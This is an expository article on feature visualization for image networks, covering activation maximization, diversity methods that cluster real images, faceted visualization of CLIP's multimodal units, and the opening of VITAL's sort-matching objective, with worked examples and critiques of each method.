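# Diversity objectives and multifaceted visualization of single units in image models

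## Why a single optimized image can mislead

Feature visualization is a family of techniques for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of the network and looks for or makes images that activate it strongly. The part is usually a unit, meaning a single number that the network computes from an image. A unit may be a neuron at one position in a layer, a channel (one filter applied at every position, with the responses summed or averaged), or the output for a class such as "bell pepper".

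The standard technique produces one picture per unit, but many units respond strongly to several kinds of image or to a continuous range of images. A single picture then shows only part of what activates the unit, or a mixture that resembles nothing the network normally receives. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) give an example from the image classifier GoogLeNet in *Feature Visualization*. Their optimized image for one mid-level unit contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. The unit responds mostly to fur texture, and the real photographs that activate it include one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

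### Activation maximization and dataset examples

The simplest way to study a unit is to run a large image collection through the network and keep the images with the highest responses. These are the unit's dataset examples. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that nothing obliges a researcher to search only among existing images. They introduced activation maximization, which treats the search as an optimization problem. If a(x) is the unit's response to image x, the aim is to find

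x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values. Without a fixed length the problem would often have no answer, since the response of a linear unit keeps growing as the contrast of its preferred pattern grows. In a deep network the maximum has no simple formula, so the method climbs towards it:

1. Start from an image of random pixel values.
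2. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the response rises as that pixel changes.
3. Take a small step in that direction: x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ and repeat until the response stops rising.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. An unconstrained search tends to end in high-frequency noise, so most later versions maximize a(x) − R(x), where the regularizer R penalizes unnatural features such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The method is still in use. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran it for 1,000 steps per image on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

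Dataset examples and optimized images fail in different ways. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), describes a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack the most informative images, and the nine highest-scoring examples, a common choice, may all show just one of several kinds of image that activate the unit. Optimization avoids the bird-and-branch problem because a pattern appears in the image only if it raises the unit's response or satisfies the regularizer. But each run produces a single extreme image, while a dataset search returns many images, including some that activate the unit only moderately.

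### Facets, polysemanticity and invariance

A facet is one of the distinct kinds of image that a unit responds strongly to. A unit with several facets is multifaceted, whether or not the facets share a meaning. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) give the example of the class output for "grocery store", which has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. They compare it with a neuron that other researchers found in the human brain, which responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry in costume and to her printed name.

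A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. In GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition. The unit's activation must be large for two distinct concepts, and intervening on that activation must change the model's behaviour associated with both. Images that activate a unit, however many, are evidence only about the first condition. Every polysemantic unit is multifaceted, but some multifaceted units, such as the grocery-store output, are not polysemantic.

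A unit is invariant to a change in an image, such as shifting a texture sideways or recolouring it, if its response stays high after the change. The images related by an invariance usually form a continuous family, whereas facets are separate kinds of image. A unit can have both, as when it responds to images of storefronts and of produce, each in a wide range of colours.

### Three small units

Units simple enough to solve by hand show how a single optimized image can mislead. Let u and v be two patterns, written as orthogonal vectors of length 1, and let the image x also have length 1. The dot product u·x measures how much of pattern u the image contains. It is 1 when x equals u and 0 when x equals v.

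Suppose a unit computes max(u·x, 0.9 v·x). It has two peaks, with a response of 1.0 at u and 0.9 at v. The gradient points along u where u·x is the larger term and along v elsewhere, so each run finds only one peak, determined by the starting image. With random starts, each peak comes up about half the time, so ten runs would almost certainly reach both. Erhan and colleagues suggested three options for a unit with several maxima: average the results, keep the strongest, or display them all. Only displaying them all describes this unit correctly. Keeping the strongest discards v, and averaging u and v and rescaling gives an image with a response of only 0.71, lower than either peak.

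Real class outputs can behave in much the same way. Nguyen and colleagues paired photographs of different types from the same class, such as ostrich heads against a blue sky and distant ostriches on a grassy plain. They made a series of blends of each pair and started activation maximization from each blend. Most results showed one type or the other, and few were hybrids. With bell peppers, runs that started from stuffed or cut-open peppers seemed to end at a whole pepper. One of their explanations is that whole peppers are much more common and so have a larger basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which the ascent leads to a given peak. If so, random restarts would rarely reach the unit's facets with smaller basins, even though those peaks exist.

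If the unit computes the sum u·x + v·x instead of the maximum, its response has a single peak of √2, or about 1.41, at the blend (u + v)/√2. Either pattern alone gives a response of 1, which is 71% of the peak. Restarting the optimization doesn't help, because every run reaches the same blend. The blend is the best possible image for the unit, but it doesn't show that the unit needs both patterns at once. If photographs commonly contain u or v but hardly ever both, the unit works in practice as a detector of either.

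The sum u·x + v·x equals (u + v)·x, so the unit is an ordinary linear filter, and its formula alone does not separate u from v. They are facets only because the images the network receives fall into two kinds.

Such blends occur in practice. According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier methods combined green and red bell peppers in the same image. Their own images for one unit in a late hidden layer looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The fifteen photographs that activated this unit most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so they suggested that it might represent "something underwater". They could not tell whether the unit itself is an amalgam or their method had failed to separate its facets.

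*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) presents optimized images for one channel of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images mix eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, while the channel's dataset examples are dogs, cats and bears. The optimized images activated the channel at 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. A unit that adds up evidence would respond this way, because an image with fragments of many animals can activate it more than an image of any one animal. Adversarial patterns may also account for some of the excess. The paper treats the channel as polysemantic, but "multifaceted" is the safer description because all the dataset examples are animals.

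The third unit comes from neuroscience. In the primary visual cortex of cats, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished two main types of neuron. Simple cells respond to a bar with a particular orientation at a particular position, while complex cells also prefer an orientation but are much less sensitive to the bar's exact position. Researchers usually model such a bar as a Gabor patch, a striped sine-wave pattern that fades towards its edges. The patch's phase determines where the light and dark stripes fall within it. A single Gabor filter followed by a threshold approximates a simple cell well.

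For complex cells the standard description is the energy model, which Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, developed for filters that extend over time as well as space. In the version for still images, u and v are Gabor patches that match in everything except phase, where they differ by 90 degrees. The unit computes

(u·x)² + (v·x)².

A patch with any intermediate phase φ can be written as x = cos φ u + sin φ v. The response to it is cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, whatever the phase. Activation maximization still returns one patch with one phase, the same kind of picture it would give for a simple cell. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, use this comparison to argue that a unit's invariances matter as much as the image that maximizes its response. Biological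 complex cells are more varied than the model. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, list direction selectivity and several forms of inhibition among the properties the model leaves out. They too caution that the optimal stimulus gives only a partial view of a nonlinear unit.

### Why restarts tend to return the same image

Running the optimization several times from different random images solves this problem for the perfect energy model. The gradient is 2(u·x)u + 2(v·x)v, which has the same phase as the part of the starting image that lies in the plane of u and v. The phase therefore stays the same during the ascent, and random starts yield random phases.

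The remedy fails if the invariance is even slightly imperfect. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells with different preferred phases. If the weights or the spacing of the phases are a little uneven, the pooled response varies somewhat with phase. In an example from Cadena and colleagues, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase but is highest at one. Gradient ascent follows even a slight upward slope, so it tends to end at that phase.

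A small change to the energy model makes the effect easy to calculate. Let the unit compute (u·x)² + 0.9(v·x)², so that every phase still gives at least 90% of the maximum response. Each gradient step multiplies the u part of the image by 1 + 2ε but the v part by only 1 + 1.8ε, so the share of v shrinks. Nearly every run that goes on long enough ends at u or at −u, which is the same patch with light and dark exchanged. Repeated runs, which found all phases in the original model, now find only one phase and its negative, although the other phases lose at most 10% of the response. In the simulated Hubel and Wiesel cell of Cadena and colleagues, four of six runs ended at the image that drove the cell most strongly.

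In one of the earliest studies of activation maximization, Erhan and colleagues tested deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders on handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They ran the optimization from nine random starts per unit and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, because the response of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of its input and could have had many separate peaks. They concluded that the responses appeared to be unimodal, and that displaying the dominant pattern gives "a good characterization of what the unit does".

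The first half of that conclusion fits their data, within limits they stated. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels the optimization no longer converged to a single maximum, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and small patches are simple to model. The second half does not follow. The sum unit has one peak but responds well to either of two patterns, and the imperfect complex cell has one best phase but responds almost as well to all the others. Agreement between restarts shows that one peak dominates the search, but not how far the image can change before the response drops. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge to similar results in larger networks too.

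A fuller picture therefore needs something besides random starts to separate the images, and researchers have used two main strategies. In the first, the researcher sorts photographs that activate the unit into kinds and optimizes an image for each. This suits a unit like the sum, whose facets exist only relative to the images that the network receives, but it can find only kinds that the collection contains. In the second, the researcher optimizes several images together, both to activate the unit and to differ from one another. This needs no photographs and can follow a continuous invariance such as phase. However, the researcher must decide what counts as a difference and how much activation to give up for it, and Olah and colleagues warn that the pressure to differ can itself put unrelated objects, such as eyes, into the images.

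## Starting the optimization from clusters of real images

In 2015 and 2016, two groups developed the first strategy, which sorts photographs into kinds and optimizes an image for each kind. Both used classifiers of the AlexNet design, which has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (fc6, fc7 and fc8), where every unit receives input from the whole layer below. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each. Layer fc8 has 1,000 output units, one for each class in ImageNet, a collection with about 1.3 million training photographs.

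Both groups compared photographs by their fc7 codes. A photograph's fc7 code is the list of its responses in that layer, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆, and the output for a class is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

y = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ + b.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* that if the fc7 codes of two photographs both make "orange" the top class, so does every code on the straight line between them. The output y also changes at a constant rate along that line. The last layer therefore puts no boundary between one kind of orange and another. Any separation between kinds arises because photographs produce codes only in some regions, and a researcher needs photographs to find those regions.

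### Masking the units outside one style

Wei and colleagues used photographs to decide which fc7 units could take part in the optimization. The units in these layers are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer's ReLU mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which of its units are on. By the chain rule, the gradient of a class output passes only through units that are on:

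∂y/∂x = w m₇ W₇ m₆ W₆ m₅ ∂p/∂x.

Here w holds the class's weights on fc7, W₇ and W₆ are the weight matrices of fc7 and fc6, p is the output of the last convolutional layer, and m₅, m₆ and m₇ are the masks. In ordinary activation maximization the masks depend on the current image and change as it changes. Wei and colleagues added a fixed mask at fc7:

1. Record the fc7 codes of many photographs of one class.
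2. Group the codes into "styles" with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each code as a weighted sum of a few patterns that have no negative entries.
3. Take the ReLU mask of one style. It keeps the fc7 units that are active in the style and sets the rest to zero.
4. Maximize the class output with this mask in place, then repeat with the masks of the other styles.

The mask can keep the optimization from blending two patterns. Suppose y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ responds to a pattern u, such as rows of produce, and h₂ to a pattern v, such as a storefront. Once an image contains a little of both patterns, the gradient points along u + v and the ascent ends at a blend, as it did for the sum unit in the previous section. With h₂ masked, no gradient passes through it and the image moves toward u alone. According to Wei and colleagues, earlier class visualizations used all the weights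 and produced composites of object parts in different styles.

The mask also changes the optimization's objective. In the example, the masked run maximizes h₁, which is only part of y. The full output is 1 at u and 1.41 at the blend. A masked image is therefore evidence about the class output only if it still activates that output strongly after the researcher removes the mask.

The published images show styles that differ in scale, colour, condition or content. A test on 180 photographs of tomatoes suggests that some styles are gradations rather than separate groups. The factorization used no labels, but one of its six styles ranked the tomatoes from diced to whole, and another ranked them roughly by how appetizing they were.

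Besides the masks derived from styles, Wei and colleagues tried random masks like those used in dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in fc6 and fc7 at each training step. They ran the optimization from two random starting images with each mask. The choice of mask affected the style of the result more than the starting image did, which fits the earlier finding that restarts alone produce little variety. They also masked positions in the last convolutional layer, whose output forms a 6 × 6 grid. The "terrier" output produced dog heads wherever they left positions unmasked. The "monastery" output produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

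The group's software page, *mNeuron*, describes a different procedure, which clusters the responses of the fully connected layers, picks the most active units in each cluster's pattern, and searches for an image that maximizes their total activation. This objective doesn't include the class output. Olah and colleagues summarize Wei and colleagues' method as clustering activations and "optimizing for the cluster centroids", which is closer to the software's procedure than to the masks in the paper.

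### The multifaceted feature visualization algorithm

Nguyen and colleagues regarded the masking work as the first multifaceted method they knew of, but objected that it showed only two facets per class output and had no systematic way to find the rest. Their own method, multifaceted feature visualization, changes only the starting image, not the network or the objective.

They suspected that ordinary activation maximization does badly on a class such as "bell pepper" because nothing specifies which kind of pepper to draw. Different areas of the image may then develop into fragments of different kinds. A blurred average of photographs of one kind might push the whole image in the same direction from the start. For a class output, the algorithm has seven steps:

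1. Collect all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class.
2. Run each photograph through the network and record its fc7 code of 4,096 numbers.
3. Reduce each code to 50 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the codes vary most.
4. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to put points with similar codes close together.
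5. Divide the map into k = 10 clusters with k-means. This procedure assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters settle.
6. In each cluster, take the 15 photographs nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel.
7. Run activation maximization from each average instead of from random pixels.

The ten averages together use at most 150 photographs, about 12% of the class, so photographs near the edges of clusters do not directly affect the starting images. Nguyen and colleagues chose 15 photographs per cluster after also trying 1, 50, 100 and 200, but did not publish the comparison.

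Their regularizer smooths the image. After each gradient step, they look for a nearby image with less total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels. They also use jitter, optimizing randomly placed windows on a canvas slightly larger than the network's input. In their tests, smoothing alone worked as well as smoothing with jitter.

A hidden unit has no class to draw photographs from, so the researchers used the 1,000 images that activated it most among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. For units with small receptive fields, they used patches of these images. They also replaced the fc7 codes with codes from the unit's own layer. For an fc6 unit, the code is the 4,096 responses of fc6. For a convolutional unit, it is the responses of all channels at one position, or 384 numbers in conv3.

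They also tried smaller collections, from 0.05% to 0.3% of the validation set (25 to 150 images), and saw no improvement. If they kept ten clusters and averaged 15 images per cluster, only the largest of these collections had enough images to fill the clusters without overlap, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a stricter selection would help.

### Facets of class outputs

Nguyen and colleagues ran the method on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The ten images for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. The "movie theater" images show interiors with rows of seats and a stage, and facades by day and by night. The "grocery store" images show rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a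 store from its parking lot. The colours looked more natural than in earlier work and the images had fewer repeated fragments of objects, though the researchers acknowledged that this comparison was subjective.

The network classified two of the grocery-store images first as "custard apple" and "fig", and second as "grocery store". Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the method had found real facets, since many training photographs in the class show little except fruit and vegetables. The labels also show that activation maximization does not make an image specific to its unit. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that maximizing the output for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to activate the output for "impala" strongly as well.

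Some of the facets' appearance may come from the starting images. Wei and colleagues reconstructed a photograph from its responses in the last convolutional layer, starting from copies with shuffled colour channels. They obtained six images with very different overall colours whose responses in that layer differed by less than 1%. If the network's responses constrain overall colour so weakly, the ascent may leave much of the starting image's colour in place. An average of yellow peppers could then lead to a yellow result because yellow does not lower the unit's response much, even if the gradient did not favour it. Recolouring the finished image and measuring the response again would help to test this explanation.

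Nguyen and colleagues considered two explanations for why mean images help. The average may supply a general layout of colours, which the optimization fills in with details. Or it may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, one or more of which the optimization recovers. In their experiment with blends of two photographs, most runs settled on one type of image. The results matched the colours and general scene of a starting photograph but not its details, such as the number of ostriches. Runs from averages of 15 photographs departed further from the starting image. The cheeseburger and the milk can, for instance, came out smaller than their outlines in the mean images. These observations fit the first explanation better, although the researchers called them inconclusive.

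The blends for "fishing reel" gave less predictable results. One of the two photographs showed a fisherman against water and sky, and the other showed a fish on grass. Runs started from the first two images at the fisherman end of the series produced close-ups of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only from the third image onward. The researchers had no explanation for this. Runs started from the fish end added more fish but no reels.

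Runs from stuffed peppers may have ended at whole ones because whole peppers have the larger basin of attraction, or because the two kinds share so much skin and colour that the starting image has too little influence. In either case, the method has missed a facet of the unit. Alternatively, the unit may hardly respond to stuffing. Stuffed peppers would then be a kind of photograph in the class but not a separate facet of the unit, and ending at whole peppers would not be a failure of the method. Covering the stuffing in real photographs and measuring the change in the unit's response would test this explanation.

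### Hidden units and the hybrids of fc6 and fc7

In the hidden layers, the images for each unit became more varied with depth. Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in conv1 and conv2. From conv3 onward, the images differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In higher layers, they differed in the number of objects, and eventually in the type of object or scene. The researchers concluded that units in higher layers are more multifaceted.

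The figure supporting this conclusion shows four facets for each of several units per layer. According to its caption, the researchers picked the images by hand to show the units' variety. The figure therefore shows that units with diverse facets exist, but not how common they are in any layer. The researchers also hand-picked the four-facet examples for class outputs. However, the figures for "bell pepper" and "fishing reel" show all ten clusters, and the comparison with earlier methods uses the classes that the earlier papers had illustrated.

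Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the opposite trend in VGG16, a classifier with thirteen convolutional layers. Sadeghi counted the ImageNet classes among the 100 images that activated each unit most, and treated units with more classes as more multifaceted. By this measure, lower layers were more multifaceted. The two results are compatible because the studies define "multifaceted" differently. An edge detector responds to edges in photographs of cups, dogs and churches, so it covers many classes, but every image optimized for it shows the same edge.

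The method failed in fc6 and fc7. Its best-known failure is the turtle and scuba diver unit in fc6. The clusters from this unit's top 1,000 images included bells, human faces and trucks as well as underwater subjects. Starting from the average of a cluster of faces or automobiles barely changed the result, which still resembled a turtle wearing goggles. For another fc6 unit, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck produced the same yellow dog combined with a bathtub. Some fc7 units also produced the same picture from every starting image, but the picture was more coherent, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

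Nguyen and colleagues considered several explanations for the hybrids:

- The clusters may be impure. With more clusters or a different objective, turtles, divers, whales and sharks might each get an image of their own.
- The units may really combine different concepts, or represent something abstract such as "something underwater", because many classes make use of them.
- The photographs may share a simple visual feature. A circular outline, vaguely like goggles, occurs in most of the images that activate the turtle unit.
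- Each unit may be a small part of a representation spread over many units, in which case its preferred image need not make sense on its own.

To choose between these explanations, the researchers applied two methods that estimate how much each pixel contributes to a unit's activation. Deconvolution gave results that were too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and automobile wheels. A detector of round outlines would produce this result, but the researchers thought a unit that responds to all these objects could too, so they concluded that it was unclear what the unit detects.

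The hand-solvable units of the previous section suggest why changing the starting image helps with some units and not others. Class outputs such as "restaurant" behave like the maximum, which has two peaks, so different starting images can lead to separate images of dining rooms and of plates of food. The turtle unit behaves like the sum, whose only peak is a blend, so the ascent would end at the same hybrid even if it started from pure clusters. Impure clusters are therefore a weak explanation for the hybrid.

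The collection of 1,000 images may add to the problem, because an image can be in the top 2% of the validation set without activating a unit strongly. For the "ostrich" output, at least 950 of the 1,000 images show something else, since the validation set has only 50 photographs per class. Nguyen and colleagues found clusters of other birds, and one consisting mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. When the optimization starts from the averages of these clusters, it "walks away" and produces ostriches. For this unit, moving away is probably correct, since the clusters may consist of images that activate it only moderately. Reporting the average response to each cluster, as a share of the unit's highest response, would show which clusters deserve to be called facets.

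To keep the image close to its cluster, the researchers tried penalizing the distance between the current image and the mean image, measured in a high-level code such as fc7. This brought no improvement in preliminary experiments. One possible reason is that the average of 15 photographs is blurry, and its code may be unlike that of any photograph in the cluster. The penalty would then keep the image close to a code that doesn't represent the cluster.

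Later in 2016, some of the same researchers published *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy et al., 2016). They optimized the input of a second network that generates realistic images, rather than optimizing pixels. For some classes they still got patches of texture or odd views instead of whole objects. In five such classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", only 2% to 18% of the training photographs showed the object in a standard view. They moved those photographs into new classes and trained a network on the enlarged set of 1,005 classes. Optimizing for the new classes then produced whole buses with wheels and windows, and standing cats. This suggests that the variety of a class's photographs had shaped the earlier images, and it supports the idea that an odd picture can reflect what a unit has learned,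 at least for class outputs.

The same paper compared the generator method with multifaceted feature visualization on hidden units. The two methods often gave similar results for what a unit detects, although the generator method did not need to start from averages of photographs. The paper also found that changing the objective can reveal a new facet. The researchers activated two class outputs together and penalized any difference between the two activations. "American lobster" with "candles" produced images of people eating lobster from a plate, and "prison" with "candles" produced a prison at night. Other pairs just merged two objects, such as a small bird with a gazelle's horns.

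### The number of clusters and the t-SNE map

The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. When k is ten, k-means returns ten clusters even if the photographs fall into three kinds or none. If k is too low, a cluster mixes several kinds and its average belongs to none of them. If k is too high, the algorithm splits one kind and produces near-duplicates. The number of distinct images therefore doesn't show how many facets the unit has, and Nguyen and colleagues left open how to find the true number. Cluster size is also hard to interpret. They suggested that the largest of the ten clusters might contain the most typical photographs, or might be a mix of leftover photographs that k-means could not divide.

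Clustering on a t-SNE map adds a further uncertainty, because the gaps on the map can exaggerate the gaps between the codes. For each photograph i, t-SNE converts the distances dᵢⱼ to the other photographs into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²).

The scale σᵢ controls roughly how many neighbours count. The method then arranges the points in two dimensions so that similar probabilities, computed from distances on the map, match the original ones as closely as possible. Adding a constant C to every original squared distance doesn't change the map, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels.

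Suppose photographs form two groups, with squared distances of 1 within each group and 9 between them. Photographs in different groups are then three times as far apart as photographs in the same group. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, so photographs in different groups are now only 0.4% further apart, but t-SNE draws the same two clear clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with almost no separation between clusters. They also found that t-SNE often absorbs distant outliers into a cluster, so it might place a rare kind of photograph in the cluster of a common kind.

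This is a more serious problem for counting facets than for making starting images. Adding a constant leaves the order of the distances unchanged, so each photograph keeps the same nearest neighbours, and an average of 15 neighbours can still be a useful starting image. The proof relies on data with almost as many dimensions as points, whereas the codes in this algorithm have 50 dimensions for about 1,300 photographs, so it doesn't show that the map of the bell peppers is wrong. A simple check would be to run k-means directly on the 50-dimensional codes, with several values of k, and see which clusters persist. Repeating the work on other units requires rewriting the program that computes the mean images, because the code released by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune omits it and includes mean images for only "bell pepper" and "movie theater".

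In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues wrote that the method "had limited success". In a 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues used nearly the same words about a list of techniques for increasing diversity that included their own. Neither publication supports this judgment with measurements, but it fits the published images, which are varied for class outputs and often nearly identical for units in fc6 and fc7.

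Olah and colleagues suggested that methods that group real images can separate features more naturally, for instance soccer balls from golf and tennis balls, though they may reveal less about how a network behaves on different data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the clustering works with any natural images, not just those in the training set, so a researcher who suspects that a unit has a facet missing from ImageNet can repeat it on another collection.

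## Steering each image toward a chosen facet

A starting image affects only the beginning of the ascent. With the turtle and scuba diver unit, the optimization ended at nearly the same hybrid whichever cluster average it started from. Two later methods put the facet into the objective, so it affects every step. Faceted feature visualization adds a term that rewards a kind of image the researcher chooses, such as text or faces. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead makes the image's internal features match those of a set of reference photographs.

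### Faceted feature visualization

Gabriel Goh developed the first method for CLIP, a model for which OpenAI trained an image network and a text network together to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report that many units late in the image network respond to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and as a written word. They inspected a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable.

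To steer an image toward faces, for example, the method has three steps:

1. Collect images of faces and a set of generic natural images.
2. Run both sets through the lower layers of the network and train a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, that comes out high for faces.
3. Run feature visualization, but maximize the unit's response plus a term based on the probe:

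f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations for image x, and f is the rest of the network up to the unit, so f(g(x)) is the unit's response. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) lists how fast the response changes with each activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)), gives a rough estimate of how much each activation contributes to the response. The probe scores these contributions.

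Goh and colleagues found that a simpler objective, f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), which scores the activations themselves, gives far worse images. They believe that the gradient in the full objective acts as a filter, reducing the weight of activations that don't contribute to the unit. Suppose a probe for text relies on white paper as well as letters, because many photographs of text contain both. The simpler objective would then add white paper to every unit's image, whereas the full objective would add it only where it raises the unit's response.

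The arithmetic is easy to follow when the unit is a weighted sum of the lower-layer activations, f = Σᵢ cᵢgᵢ. The whole objective then becomes

Σᵢ cᵢ(1 + wᵢ)gᵢ,

so the probe rescales the weights that the unit already has. An activation with cᵢ = 0 stays at zero however strongly the probe associates it with the facet.

Adding the probe's output to the objective can separate the two patterns of the sum unit, u·x + v·x, which no choice of starting image can do. If the probe's weights are 0.5 for u and −0.5 for v, the objective becomes 1.5 u·x + 0.5 v·x. It peaks at an image made mostly of u, which still produces 89% of the unit's maximum response. Strengthening the weights to 1 and −1 makes the objective 2 u·x, which peaks at u alone, but the unit's response falls to 71% of its maximum.

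The formula has two weaknesses. First, for the unit max(u·x, 0.9 v·x), the gradient with respect to v·x is zero wherever u·x is the larger term, so a positive probe weight on v has no effect there. A starting image that already contains v would help more. Second, the formula can strengthen activations that inhibit the unit. If cᵢ is −1 and the probe's weight wᵢ is −2, then cᵢ(1 + wᵢ) is +1, and the optimization increases an activation that lowers the unit's response.

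### The facets of the Spider-Man unit

The best-known multimodal unit in CLIP responds to Spider-Man. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a web page about the research, has visualizations under seven labels: any, text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature. The article also uses a facet for pose. Goh and colleagues trained the probes for architecture, indoor and nature on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. They combined two portrait collections, FairFace and Flickr-Faces-HQ, for faces, and used the boxes drawn around objects in the VOC2012 dataset for pose.

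The images known to activate the Spider-Man unit show which of these facets have something to find:

- **Text:** the unit responds to a picture of the word "spider".
- **Face:** it responds to the hero in his mask, to his secret identity Peter Parker, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics.
- **Logo:** it responds to spider-themed icons.
- **Nature:** it responds to spiders.
- **Architecture and indoor:** Goh and colleagues describe no response to buildings or rooms.

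The optimization also returns an image for the last two facets. The image alone is not enough to tell whether the unit responds to skyscrapers, which are common in Spider-Man films, or whether the probe produced a façade from activations that contribute very little to the unit.

The main objection to the method is that the researcher picks the facets, and the method produces an image for each one whether or not the unit responds to it. This could mislead readers about CLIP's "mental illness" unit, which responds most strongly to words such as "depression" and "psychology", and more weakly to faces that look sad or stressed. A steered image of a sad face might look as convincing as one of the words, and a reader comparing them would think the unit responds equally strongly to both. The face facet is better supported for the emotion units. Their steered images show smiling, crying and wide-eyed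 shock, and these units also respond to facial expressions in photographs.

A fixed list of facets also leaves some out. CLIP's finance unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The text probe can find the string, but no probe covers household objects, so the piggy bank might turn up only in the unsteered image. Optimization can still produce something unexpected within a facet. One of the first visualizations of a unit for South Africa contained the text "Imbewu", which the researchers then learned was the name of a South African television drama.

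### Checking that a facet activates the unit

The first check is to report f(g(x)) for each image after the optimization, without the probe term. Goh and colleagues express activations on photographs in standard deviations from zero because the raw scale is arbitrary. More than 90% of the images that activate CLIP's Donald Trump unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero are related to Trump.

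A unit's activation on a steered image should be compared with its activation on its unsteered image, on ordinary photographs of the same kind, and on images steered toward the same facet for other units. If a face image activates a unit at 25, while ordinary faces average 1 and face images made for other units average 3, the unit clearly responds to something specific in that face. If the activation were only 4, most of what the image shows would probably come from the probe used to steer it.

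Comparing the unit's activation on the steered and unsteered images shows whether a facet belongs to the unit's strong responses or its medium ones. This matters for units such as the one for East Africa, for which Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols, while the medium responses, which were much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. An image steered toward faces would show the second kind, and its activation should be reported with it to make this clear.

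Real photographs provide a further check on text facets. Goh and colleagues looked for units that seemed sensitive to particular words, then pasted those words onto 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The model classified 36.4% of the photographs as piggy banks when "$$$" was added and 95.4% as waste containers when "trash" was added, although the text covered less than 8% of the pixels. These figures measure the model's classification, but recording the unit's response to the same photographs would test the facet directly.

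### Sort matching in VITAL

Görgün and colleagues remove the unit's activation from the objective. Instead, they minimize the difference between the generated image's activations in several layers and those of reference photographs in the same layers. They compare the activations by sort matching. For example, suppose that at four positions in one channel, the generated image gives the activations (3, 1, 8, 2) and a reference photograph gives (5, 0, 4, 1).

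1. Sort both lists, which gives 1, 2, 3, 8 and 0, 1, 4, 5.
2. Pair the values by rank. The target for 1 is 0, for 2 it is 1, for 3 it is 4, and for 8 it is 5.
3. Put the targets in the order of the generated image: (4, 0, 5, 1).
4. Take the mean squared difference: (1 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3.

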